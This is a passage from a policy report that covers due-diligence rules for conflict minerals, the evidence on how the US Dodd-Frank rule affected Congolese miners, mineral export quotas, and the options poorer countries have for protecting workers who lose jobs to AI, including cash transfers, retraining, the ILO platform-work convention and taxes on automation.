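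Apple took the allegations about certification more seriously. It said it had told suppliers that their smelters must stop buying tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold from Congo and Rwanda, because it was concerned that certification no longer provided the necessary checks. It didn't explain how smelters that mix ore from many countries could comply. Apple also stopped naming the smelters in its supply chain in its 2024 report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

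### Who has to check, and what happens if they don't

Four sets of rules apply to these supply chains. Each imposes all or part of due diligence, a company's duty to find, prevent and report abuses in its own operations and supply chain.

| Rule | Who it covers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| OECD guidance | Any company buying minerals from conflict or high-risk areas | None of its own |
| US conflict minerals rule | Companies that report to the SEC and need tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold for their products | Possible SEC action for not filing; none for buying conflict minerals |
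| EU conflict minerals regulation | EU importers of the same four minerals and metals above yearly volume limits | Set by each member state |
| EU due diligence directive, from July 2029 | EU companies with 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover; foreign companies with €1.5 billion in EU turnover; some franchisors | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover |

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, advises companies to take five steps: set up a system for managing suppliers, identify risks, respond to them, arrange independent audits of smelters and report every year. Companies should immediately stop buying from a supplier if there is a reasonable risk that it has links to armed groups or serious abuses. The guidance is voluntary, but the US and EU rules on conflict minerals rely on it.

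The US rule comes from Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and covers minerals from Congo and its neighbours. Companies must first ask their suppliers where the minerals came from. If the answers point to the region, they must investigate further and publish a report. But since April 2017 SEC staff have said they won't recommend action against companies that skip the investigation, and Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026) confirms that this relief still applied to the latest reports. Kavanagh's *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says* notes that a company that discovers it has funded an armed group only has to report it. Companies that don't file at all risk enforcement, according to Mondaq's *GAO reports on conflict minerals compliance in 2022*.

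The US government can also punish traders with sanctions. In August 2025 the Treasury sanctioned a Congolese mining cooperative and two Hong Kong companies for trading conflict minerals. The cooperative denies trading conflict minerals from Rubaya. One of the Hong Kong companies had been buying from the Rwandan exporter Tawotin, which then found another buyer.

Even the reporting duty may not last. In June 2026 the chairman and vice chairman of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) asked President Trump to end, revise or waive it. They argued that it drives American companies out of central Africa and leaves the minerals to China. They also cited an estimate that compliance had cost $709 million, which is about $540,000 for each of the 1,321 companies that filed in 2014. Trump doesn't appear to have decided yet.

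The EU regulation has applied since 2021. It covers companies that import ore or metal but not those that import finished goods, so a company bringing servers into Europe has no duties under it. In 2025 the EU recognised RMI's audit programme, and importers can rely on it to show they meet their obligations. If Global Witness is right about the audits, an importer could comply with the law and still buy metal from Rubaya.

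The due diligence directive is broader because it also covers human rights and environmental harm outside war zones. That could include evictions around copper and cobalt mines, which the conflict minerals rules do not cover. But the EU narrowed the directive before it took effect, through a revision in force since 18 March 2026. DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive* gives the new thresholds. Global Witness wants the EU to cover companies with 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover, as the original directive would have.

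The maximum fine for a company that just meets the new turnover threshold would be €45 million. According to White & Case's *Simplified, not abandoned*, national law will decide whether victims can sue, and companies need to review their checks only every five years unless something significant changes. A mine can evict a whole neighbourhood in less than five years. Civil society groups have condemned the "gutting" of the directive, though the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes that the core duty to investigate the full supply chain survives.

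### Whether the US rule hurt Congolese miners

The US law was meant to cut off armed groups' income, but it first took away many miners' income. Companies could avoid the cost of tracing minerals, and the risk of bad publicity, by not buying from Congo. In September 2010 President Joseph Kabila also banned small-scale mining in three eastern provinces for six months. By the time the ban ended, major electronics companies had said they would refuse metal from smelters unless the smelters could prove they weren't funding conflict. A Malaysian smelter that had bought up to 80% of eastern Congo's tin stopped buying there.

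*More legislation, more violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018) describes a broad consensus that the slowdown immediately damaged miners' living conditions. It cites research suggesting that the de facto ban took away the livelihoods of hundreds of thousands of people. Some Chinese buyers kept buying, but at a very large discount. Kabila's ban makes it hard to say how much of the early loss the American law caused.

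Violence also increased. Stoop and colleagues compared territories in eastern Congo between 2004 and 2015, using data on 2,282 small-scale mines. In a territory with an average number of gold mines, the law raised the incidence of battles by 44%, looting by 51% and violence against civilians by 28%, compared with averages before the law.

An earlier study by Parker and Vadheim offers an explanation. An armed group that taxes a tin mine every month has a reason to let the miners keep working. When buyers disappear, there is nothing left to tax, so the group may rob nearby villages or fight for a gold mine, since gold is easy to smuggle. Unemployed miners may also join armed groups for the pay.

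Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* (2024). They compared changes in conflict in mining areas with changes elsewhere from 2010 to 2019, both in the African countries the law covers and in those it doesn't. After companies began filing reports in 2014, conflict in the covered mining areas fell by about 35% relative to other areas. Within eastern Congo, conflict fell where tin, tantalum and tungsten mines were common, but there was weak evidence that it rose around gold mines.

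The two results are compatible if the law caused a temporary surge in violence. Suppose a territory had 10 violent incidents a year before 2010, 15 during the boycott and 11 after 2014. Comparing the years after 2014 with those before 2010 would show a 10% increase, while comparing them with the boycott years would show a 27% fall. Baik and colleagues' data start in 2010, so their baseline includes the boycott years.

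The study covering the longest period supports the less favourable view. *Conflict Minerals* (2024), by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, analysed data from 2004 to 2022 and found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo. It also found that the rule was associated with a spread of violence around gold mines.

GAO also found some benefits. Companies know more about their suppliers than before, and households near mines with tracing schemes reported less interference by undisciplined soldiers. Still, about 62% of the companies that investigated the origin of their minerals in 2023 couldn't determine it.

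Miners may also have had fewer buyers. *The Impact of Dodd-Frank and the Huawei Shock* (2025) suggests that the rule helped create monopolies in the mineral trade, and that relaxing it didn't restore competition. The market became more flexible only in 2019, when a surge in demand linked to the Chinese company Huawei forced buyers to find new suppliers. If so, repealing the rule now might do little for miners.

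### Leaving or staying

A boycott can lower the price of ore without reducing an armed group's income. Traders at Rubaya pay M23 a tax of $4 per kilogram of coltan, according to Global Witness. At 120 tonnes a month, that is $480,000, or 60% of the $800,000 that UN experts estimate M23 earns from coltan there. If Western buyers leave and the remaining buyers pay $10 less per kilogram, the diggers and traders lose that $10, but M23 can still collect its $4. M23 loses money only if less ore is sold because diggers give up, or if it has to cut the tax to keep them working.

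Continuing to buy makes sense where buyers can improve conditions, for instance by paying for inspectors at a legal mine or making purchases conditional on better safety. They have no such influence at Rubaya, where a worker told Global Witness that M23 beats and fines people who disobey.

Global Witness recommends that companies stop buying Rwandan coltan until M23 leaves Rubaya, unless they check the ore's origin and grade directly before export. The exception matters because Rwanda has coltan mines of its own, and a complete boycott would put their workers out of work too. Testing ore also costs less than no longer buying from a country, at least for a company that would have to find a new supplier. Apple's instruction to its suppliers has no such exception, so it could hurt miners in Congo and Rwanda who have nothing to do with M23.

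### Congo's cobalt quotas

Producer countries can also change the terms of trade themselves. In late 2025 Congo replaced its ban on cobalt exports with quotas of 96,600 tonnes a year for 2026 and 2027, less than half of what it produced in 2024. The government wanted to raise the price, which had fallen because of a glut.

The IEA now expects cobalt supply in 2035 to fall more than 25% short of demand, up from just over 15% in its previous outlook, and links the change to the quotas. A shortage gives Congo more bargaining power but also gives battery makers another reason to switch to cobalt-free designs.

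The quotas increase sales revenue only if the price rises enough to more than offset the lower volume. For example, a mine that exported 10,000 tonnes at $25,000 a tonne would have earned $250 million. Under a quota of 4,500 tonnes, it would need a price above about $55,600 a tonne to earn more. Congo's mining code sets a 10% royalty on cobalt and reserves 15% of royalties for local authorities, so $250 million in sales should bring them $3.75 million. A higher price helps local people only if sales revenue rises and officials spend the money on them.

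The export quotas could easily hurt small-scale diggers, who sell to trading depots. A depot that can't get its cobalt exported has little reason to keep buying. The quotas are also unlikely to save anyone's land around Kolwezi, because companies there can keep digging for copper and store the cobalt. The quotas don't require companies to refine cobalt in Congo, so they don't by themselves create a need for land for new refineries.

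### Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore

Indonesia has gone further by forcing companies to process its nickel locally. It banned exports of raw ore in 2014, relaxed the ban in 2017 and restored it in full in January 2020. Nickel goes mainly into stainless steel and batteries, so AI contributes little to the demand. But the policy is a model for other countries that want to earn more from their minerals than they would by exporting raw ore.

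The ban worked by the usual economic measures. Chinese companies built huge smelting complexes at Morowali on Sulawesi and Weda Bay on Halmahera, which employ tens of thousands of people. Nickel exports grew from a few billion dollars a year to more than $30 billion in 2022, by the government's count. The export figure overstates Indonesia's gain, because foreign owners keep much of the profit and many smelters received tax holidays. The work can also be dangerous. An explosion at a Morowali smelter in December 2023 killed 21 people.

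Local processing has also taken land and damaged fishing. A smelting complex needs land for a port, workers' housing, the mines that supply it and usually its own coal-fired power stations. Villagers around Weda Bay have told campaign groups that companies took their farmland or pressed them to sell it cheaply, and fishers there complain of polluted water. Mining concessions on Halmahera overlap the forest of the O Hongana Manyawa, an Indigenous people, some of whom avoid contact with outsiders.

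Some of these losses would have happened without the ban, since ore for export also has to be mined. The smelters, power stations and ports, and the jobs in them, are a more direct result of the policy. A young man from a nearby village may earn more at a smelter than he could from fishing, while his parents lose their garden and their catch. Chinese smelters that had relied on Indonesian ore also bought more from the Philippines, so the ban may have moved some mining, and the displacement it causes, to another poor country.

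## Social protection, retraining and taxes on automation

Unemployment insurance normally covers workers whose employers registered them and paid contributions. Most workers in poor countries have no such employer. According to the World Bank, 60–80% of workers in many low- and middle-income countries have no formal social insurance. Three out of four people in low-income countries would get no benefits if they lost their jobs.

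Automation could widen this gap. In the simulation by Montes-Rojas and colleagues, AI that replaces formal workers pushes people into informal work, where they usually stop paying contributions. Insurance also does nothing for people who miss out on work because companies never create the jobs, since they have no wage to insure. The World Bank expects emerging markets to create only about 420 million jobs over the next ten years, while 1.2 billion people there reach working age.

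### Severance and portable accounts

Severance pay is the simplest protection, and the employer pays for it. Kenyan law gives a redundant worker at least 15 days' pay for each year of service. A tea picker who earns $150 a month and has worked on an estate for 26 years could claim about $2,000, or 13 months' wages.

Workers often don't receive the severance pay they are due. Brusentsev, Newhouse and Vroman (2012) found in household surveys that only a third of Indonesian workers entitled to severance received any, and that workers on average collected 40% of what they were legally owed. Companies also owe the most severance when they are shrinking or closing, which is when they have the least cash.

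Chile's unemployment insurance avoids this problem by collecting the money in advance. For a permanent employee, 2.2% of wages goes into her own account, which she keeps when she changes jobs. Her employer pays another 0.8% into a shared solidarity fund, and the state adds to it. A worker on $800 a month saves about $630 in three years, less than one month's pay, so low-paid workers also need the shared fund. Its drawback is that it can delay people's return to work. Van Ours, Vodopivec and Reyes (2010) found signs of this among people drawing on the shared fund, but not among those living on their own savings.

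Unlike Chile's scheme, Rwanda's EjoHeza doesn't require an employer. It is a voluntary savings scheme that began in 2017. Anyone with a national digital identity can pay in by phone, there is no minimum contribution, and the government covers the running costs. It took five years to reach 3 million savers. But EjoHeza is for long-term saving, so it does little for a taxi driver who needs money for food this month. Someone who puts in $1 a month will have about $60 after five years, before any returns.

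Governments can contribute money for people who earn too little to save. Thailand subsidises pension premiums for informal workers, and Costa Rica pays part of self-employed workers' contributions. These schemes extend pensions but do not replace lost wages.

### Cash transfers

Cash transfers, which taxpayers or foreign donors fund, do not require an employer or a history of contributions, so they can reach informal workers and people who have never had a job.

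One of the best trials comes from northern Uganda, where the government invited groups of young people to apply for grants of about $400 a person to learn and start a trade, then chose among 535 groups by lottery. Blattman, Fiala and Martinez (2014) found that after four years the recipients worked 17% more hours and earned 38% more than applicants who did not get grants. This is evidence against the fear that free money makes people idle. The grants brought years of extra income but did not raise earnings permanently, because when the same researchers went back after nine years, the other applicants had caught up in employment, earnings and consumption.

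A larger trial in Kenya, a lower-middle-income country, also measured the effects on neighbours (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022). More than 10,500 poor households across 653 villages received about $1,000 each. Each dollar raised local output by about $2.50, and prices hardly rose. Households that received nothing also gained, because recipients spent money in local shops. The reverse happened in Kericho, where shops lost the pickers' custom. However, donors paid for the transfers, and much of the extra spending would have disappeared if the government had taxed the same villages to fund them.

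The hardest problem with social protection is its cost. In a country with an income of $700 a head, paying $10 a month to a third of the population would take 5.7% of national income. Low-income countries now spend 1.6% of GDP on all social protection. The World Bank suggests redirecting subsidies for fossil fuels, farming and fishing, which it puts at 8% of GDP worldwide. But most of that figure is the estimated cost of pollution and other damage that governments don't charge for. Governments could redirect only the small part that is cash, so poor countries would still need new taxes or foreign aid.

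Paying only poor households costs less than paying more people, but officials have to be able to identify those households. In Bangladesh, an AI system that used mobile phone data identified poor households less accurately than traditional methods did.

The World Bank also wants payments to start automatically when, for example, unemployment claims rise sharply in an occupation. It takes the idea from programmes in the Sahel that release cash after early signs of drought. Drought is much easier to detect than lost work, because satellites can measure rainfall over anyone's field, while informal workers don't file unemployment claims. The trial in Niger that the Bank cites tested savings groups, coaching and grants for women who already received regular transfers, so it is good evidence for those additions but not for automatic triggers.

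How quickly a government can get money to people depends mostly on what is already in place. Togo could pay informal workers by phone from April 2020, early in the pandemic, because mobile money was already widespread there.

### Public works

In a public works scheme, the government pays people to build roads or dig irrigation channels. Low pay and hard work discourage people who don't need the money, so officials don't have to decide who is poor.

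The results of public jobs schemes vary widely. Beegle, Galasso and Goldberg (2017) tested Malawi's national scheme with a randomised design and found no improvement in food security. Households that didn't take part may have done worse. In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2023) studied a reform that made payments under the national rural jobs scheme more reliable. It raised participating households' earnings by 14%. Other work accounted for 86% of the gain, because private employers had to pay more once labourers had a dependable alternative.

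The Indian result matters for displaced farm workers because a tea picker who can get paid work from the state is in a stronger position when an estate offers her fewer hours. But the scheme has to be large and reliable to have this effect, and manual work suits few former call centre agents.

### What retraining achieves

Governments often report how many people they train. The World Bank mentions 78,000 vocational students in Kenya who achieved "AI fluency" through short courses, and a South African training company that helped 85% of its graduates find work. Neither figure shows how many would have found jobs without the training.

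Trials with a comparison group are much less encouraging. McKenzie (2017) reviewed studies in developing countries and found that vocational training raised employment by about 2.3 percentage points on average. If a course costs $1,000, each additional job costs more than $43,000, or about 24 years of a tea picker's wages. Hirshleifer, McKenzie and colleagues (2016) followed nearly 6,000 applicants to courses for unemployed people in Turkey. The effect on employment was close to zero, and modest gains in job quality had disappeared after three years.

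Some training programmes do better. Alfonsi, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) compared two kinds of six-month training for young Ugandans. Training inside a firm raised employment quickly, but the gains faded. The gains from vocational courses came more slowly but lasted, probably because graduates had certificates to show other employers. US research cited by the World Bank also supports teaching transferable skills rather than training people for AI-intensive occupations.

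Most of these trials involved young jobseekers. A machine operator who loses her job at 50 is harder to help, and in Colombia the use of robots in the United States hurt older workers most. Courses also can't create vacancies. The Bank cites the data-labelling company Sama as an example of combining digital training with job referrals, but Sama is now closing down.

Who should pay for training depends on who benefits from it. Employers know which skills they need, but they hesitate to pay for skills that a worker can take to a competitor. South Africa charges employers a levy that funds training across each industry, so a firm can't avoid the cost by poaching trained workers. Informal workers have no employer to pay a levy for them, so governments would have to fund their courses. Upper-middle-income countries spend less than 0.1% of GDP on labour market programmes, compared with up to 0.35%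 in high-income countries. Given the trial results, a government would find it hard to justify spending much more on ordinary courses before testing them.

### The convention on platform work

Many data workers find their tasks through online platforms that treat them as self-employed. On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Conference adopted the first binding global standards for platform work, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). Littler's *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers* reports that the vote was 406 to 8, with the United States against. A World Bank estimate quoted in WageIndicator's *A Historic Milestone for Platform Workers Worldwide* put the number of platform workers at between 154 million and 435 million in 2023.

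The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers formal and informal workers, whether they work online or on location. Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work among the activities the convention addresses. Countries that ratify it must make platforms tell workers how automated systems monitor them and allocate tasks. If a system closes a worker's account or withholds her pay, she can ask for a review, which must involve a person.

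The economic protections are weaker. Governments must guarantee the minimum wage only to workers in an employment relationship, and need only consider extending it to the self-employed. Platform workers' social security must be no worse than that of other workers with the same status, so an annotator in Dhaka whom the law treats as self-employed would get the same as other self-employed Bangladeshis, which is usually nothing. Governments must take steps to classify workers correctly, based mainly on how they actually work, so some annotators could gain employee status. They can also exclude limited categories of platforms or workers from the convention. In *Why ILO's New Convention On Platform Work Falls Short On Gender Inclusion*, Hiriyur (2026) criticises the convention for overlooking the overlapping disadvantages of platform workers from marginalised groups.

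Few of these rules deal with automation itself. If a model learns to draw boxes around pedestrians and an annotator stops getting tasks, the platform hasn't closed her account, and nothing in the convention requires it to give her notice or severance. It is also less clear whether the convention covers people employed in an outsourcing company's office, as Sama's annotators were.

One article says the law of the country where the work takes place should "preferably" govern the terms. This could help with disputes like the one between Kenyan moderators and Meta, whose lawyers denied that a Kenyan court had power over the company. But "preferably" still allows contracts and national laws to set a different rule.

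The convention is not yet in force. It takes effect a year after two countries have ratified it, so it could not take effect before June 2027, and it will bind only the countries that ratify it. Unions in Mauritius were still lobbying their government in September 2026, according to BWI's *Mauritius*. RIPESS (2026), a network for cooperatives and similar enterprises, points out that negotiators also ran out of time to finish a companion recommendation with detailed guidance. Governments will have to work out many details themselves.

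Platforms can respond to higher standards by moving the work to a cheaper country or automating it sooner, but wages are often too small a part of the price for higher pay to decide whether they do. Perrigo reported in TIME in 2023 that Kenyan labellers earned $1.32 to $2.00 an hour for work for which OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama said this rate covered all its costs. Doubling a $2 wage would have raised the client's bill by 16%. Self-employed annotators who compete directly with people in other countries are less protected from losing work this way, and a standard works for them only if many countries adopt it.

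### How a subsidy can buy pointless automation

Suppose a factory pays a worker $3,000 a year, and a machine that does the same work also costs $3,000 a year. If the worker could do equally valuable work elsewhere, switching to the machine would save society nothing. The government then offers to pay 20% of the cost of machines.

| Dollars a year | Without subsidy | With subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's wage | 3,000 | 3,000 |
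| Full cost of the machine | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| What the factory pays for the machine | 3,000 | 2,400 |
| Factory's gain from switching | 0 | 600 |
| Cost to taxpayers | 0 | 600 |
| Combined gain | 0 | 0 |

The factory buys the machine and gains $600, all of it from taxpayers. It would even buy a machine with a full cost of $3,700, wasting $700 a year, because its own share would be only $2,960.

The loss is larger if the worker can't find an equally good job. If she ends up selling vegetables and adds only $1,500 a year to the economy, society has spent $3,000 on a machine to free up labour worth half as much. This makes such subsidies especially costly in places with few formal jobs.

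Tax breaks for machines and payroll taxes on workers both encourage firms to replace workers with machines. American businesses pay less than 5% tax on automation equipment and software, compared with an average of 25% in payroll and income taxes on labour over the past four decades. The World Bank advises developing countries not to copy this, since millions of young people there enter the labour market every year. The bias arises mainly in formal firms, because informal employers seldom pay payroll tax.

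Governments say investment incentives bring in factories that would otherwise go elsewhere. Viet Nam offered tax breaks and gained millions of manufacturing jobs while its robot numbers rose sharply. But a country can compete for factories without favouring machines by tying the incentive to jobs or to the investment as a whole. Ending a tax break also raises money and doesn't require officials to decide what counts as a robot.

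### Taxing robots and AI directly

A robot tax raises the cost of machines. Economists who support one usually want it low or temporary. Costinot and Werning (2023) calculated an optimal rate of 1–3.7% for the United States. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) favour a tax only while workers who trained for routine jobs are still of working age, since younger people can choose other occupations. The measure South Korea announced in 2017, which newspapers called the world's first robot tax, only reduced an existing tax break.

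A low tax would do little to deter automation where machines are clearly cheaper than workers. In Kenya, a 10% tax on a $133,000 tea harvester would come to $13,300, or about $2,700 a year over the machine's life. The estate saves about $124,000 a year by using the machine, so it would still buy it. Shared among 100 dismissed pickers, the revenue would give each $133, less than a month's pay. Even a 100% tax on an AI agent that answers a $2 call for 10 cents would raise its cost to only 20 cents.

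A low tax stops automation that is barely profitable, which in the task model creates the least new demand for workers. But an exporting country that taxes machines when its competitors don't may lose orders to them. If Bangladesh taxed automatic cutters, some of its customers would buy from Viet Nam instead, and Bangladesh would lose sewing jobs. For most poor countries, dropping subsidies for machines is safer than taxing them.

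### When the profits are in another country

Mexico can't tax a robot in Ohio, and the Philippines can't tax an AI agent that answers American calls from an American data centre. The governments that could tax the profits have no obligation to workers displaced abroad.

A digital services tax is meant to reach foreign technology companies by taxing their revenue from local customers, whether or not they have an office in the country. Kenya charged 1.5% from 2021 and replaced this in late 2024 with a tax that works out at 3% of sales. That equals a tenth of the profit of a company with a 30% margin, but more than the whole profit of one with a 2% margin. Companies can also pass the tax on to their customers, who include small local businesses.

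The United States regards these taxes as discrimination against its companies and has threatened tariffs in response. India abolished its 6% levy on online advertising in April 2025, and Canada dropped its tax two months later.

Even without this pressure, such taxes would miss much of the damage. When an American bank replaces a Manila call centre with American software, nobody in the Philippines buys the software, so the country has no sale to tax. Low spending also limits the revenue. More than half the users of the leading chatbots were in developing countries in 2025, but many use free versions.

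A plan negotiated through the OECD would instead assign a quarter of the largest multinationals' profits above 10% of revenue to the countries where their customers are. A company with $100 billion in revenue and $40 billion in profit would have $7.5 billion of its profit taxed this way. A country with 1% of the company's sales could tax $75 million of that, raising about $19 million at a 25% rate. The plan can't work without American support, which it lacks. Governments are negotiating a separate tax convention at the United Nations, but the United States has walked out of those talks as well.

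### Korinek and Stiglitz on sharing the gains

In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue that AI could leave some poorer countries worse off overall. These countries' main advantage in world trade is plentiful labour, which labour-saving technology makes less valuable. Suppose a country sells call centre work at $10 an hour and buys computers at $1,000 each, so a thousand hours of work pays for ten computers. If competition from AI pushes the hourly price down to $7, the same work pays for only seven, and the country is poorer even if nobody loses a job.

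Korinek and Stiglitz also expect AI markets to favour a few dominant companies, mostly in rich countries. A government can in principle tax the winners within its own country and compensate the losers, but no government can do this for the world, so a country that loses out may get nothing. They therefore call for international cooperation on taxing these companies, stronger competition policy, and intellectual property rules that give poorer countries cheaper access to new technology.

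Their argument is theoretical and predates ChatGPT. Prices have since collapsed and companies have released capable models that anyone can adapt, so access has so far become cheaper than they feared. This may not last, since the World Bank finds that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen since 2020. The point about trade also holds even if access is cheap, because a Filipino agent can use the same AI as her former client and still be out of work.

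*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies voluntarily promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. In one illustrative schedule, a company gives 1% of its profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and a higher percentage of profits above that. With world output at about $120 trillion, a company with $200 billion in profit would give $800 million, or 0.4% of its profit. The clause is meant for a future in which AI companies are far richer than today, so it would do little for people who lose work before then.

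Rich countries could afford larger sums. The World Bank counts 43 million workers in low- and middle-income countries who are highly exposed to AI but poorly placed to use it. It describes them as about 10% of employment there, though that must be a share of a much narrower group than everyone with a job. Paying each of them $50 a month for a year would cost about $26 billion. Five American companies expect to invest some $775 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, thirty times as much. The obstacle is political, since American voters and shareholders would have to agree to pay.

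### Adopt, adapt, then advance

By contrast, the World Development Report 2026 treats slow adoption as the greater danger. It advises poorer countries to adopt existing AI tools first, then adapt them to local needs, and to build advanced models only if they can afford to. The World Bank expects most countries to gain the most from adaptation. A medical tool trained on data from rich countries recommended too many laboratory tests in Nigeria, but in Ghana a mathematics tutor designed for basic phones gave pupils nearly a year's extra learning for as little as $5 each.

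Adapting AI can be cheap. Malawi had about 35 hours of good audio in Chichewa, its main language, for training speech software. Agreements with broadcasters and public agencies raised this to more than 10,000 hours, at less than $10 per hour of audio. Adopting AI in the first place often costs more, because fewer than half the people in low-income countries have electricity.

The Bank supports its warning by comparing Britain with India. Britain was about four times as rich per person when the Industrial Revolution began, and ten times as rich by the end of the 20th century. British rule complicates the comparison, because for much of that time Indian governments couldn't freely choose their own industrial policy. But the cloth trade does support the Bank, since machine-made British cloth took markets from Indian hand weavers who had adopted no machines.

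The same is true of call centres now. If the Philippine government discouraged AI, American clients could still use it, and the country would suffer the losses without the gains. This is a strong argument against trying to keep AI out, but it is weaker for work that faces no foreign competition, such as government clerks' jobs, where a country can decide how fast to adopt AI.

The Bank's growth estimates are also less encouraging than its message. In its most optimistic scenario for the 2020s, AI raises yearly growth from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing countries and from 1.2% to 3.6% in advanced ones. Developing countries' lead in growth shrinks from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3, so they catch up much more slowly. The Bank would reply that this is a reason to adopt AI faster, since it attributes about two-thirds of the difference in productivity gains to developing countries' slower adoption.

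Faster adoption won't by itself help the people who lose work. A weather forecast that saves a farmer in Telangana up to $560 does nothing for a dismissed call centre agent in Hyderabad, the state's capital. The World Bank accepts this and calls for wider social protection alongside adoption. Protection may come later than adoption, because a company can start using a chatbot within weeks, while systems for paying benefits typically take years to build. Rwanda, the only low-income country that has published a national AI strategy, began enrolling informal workers in EjoHeza years before ChatGPT existed.
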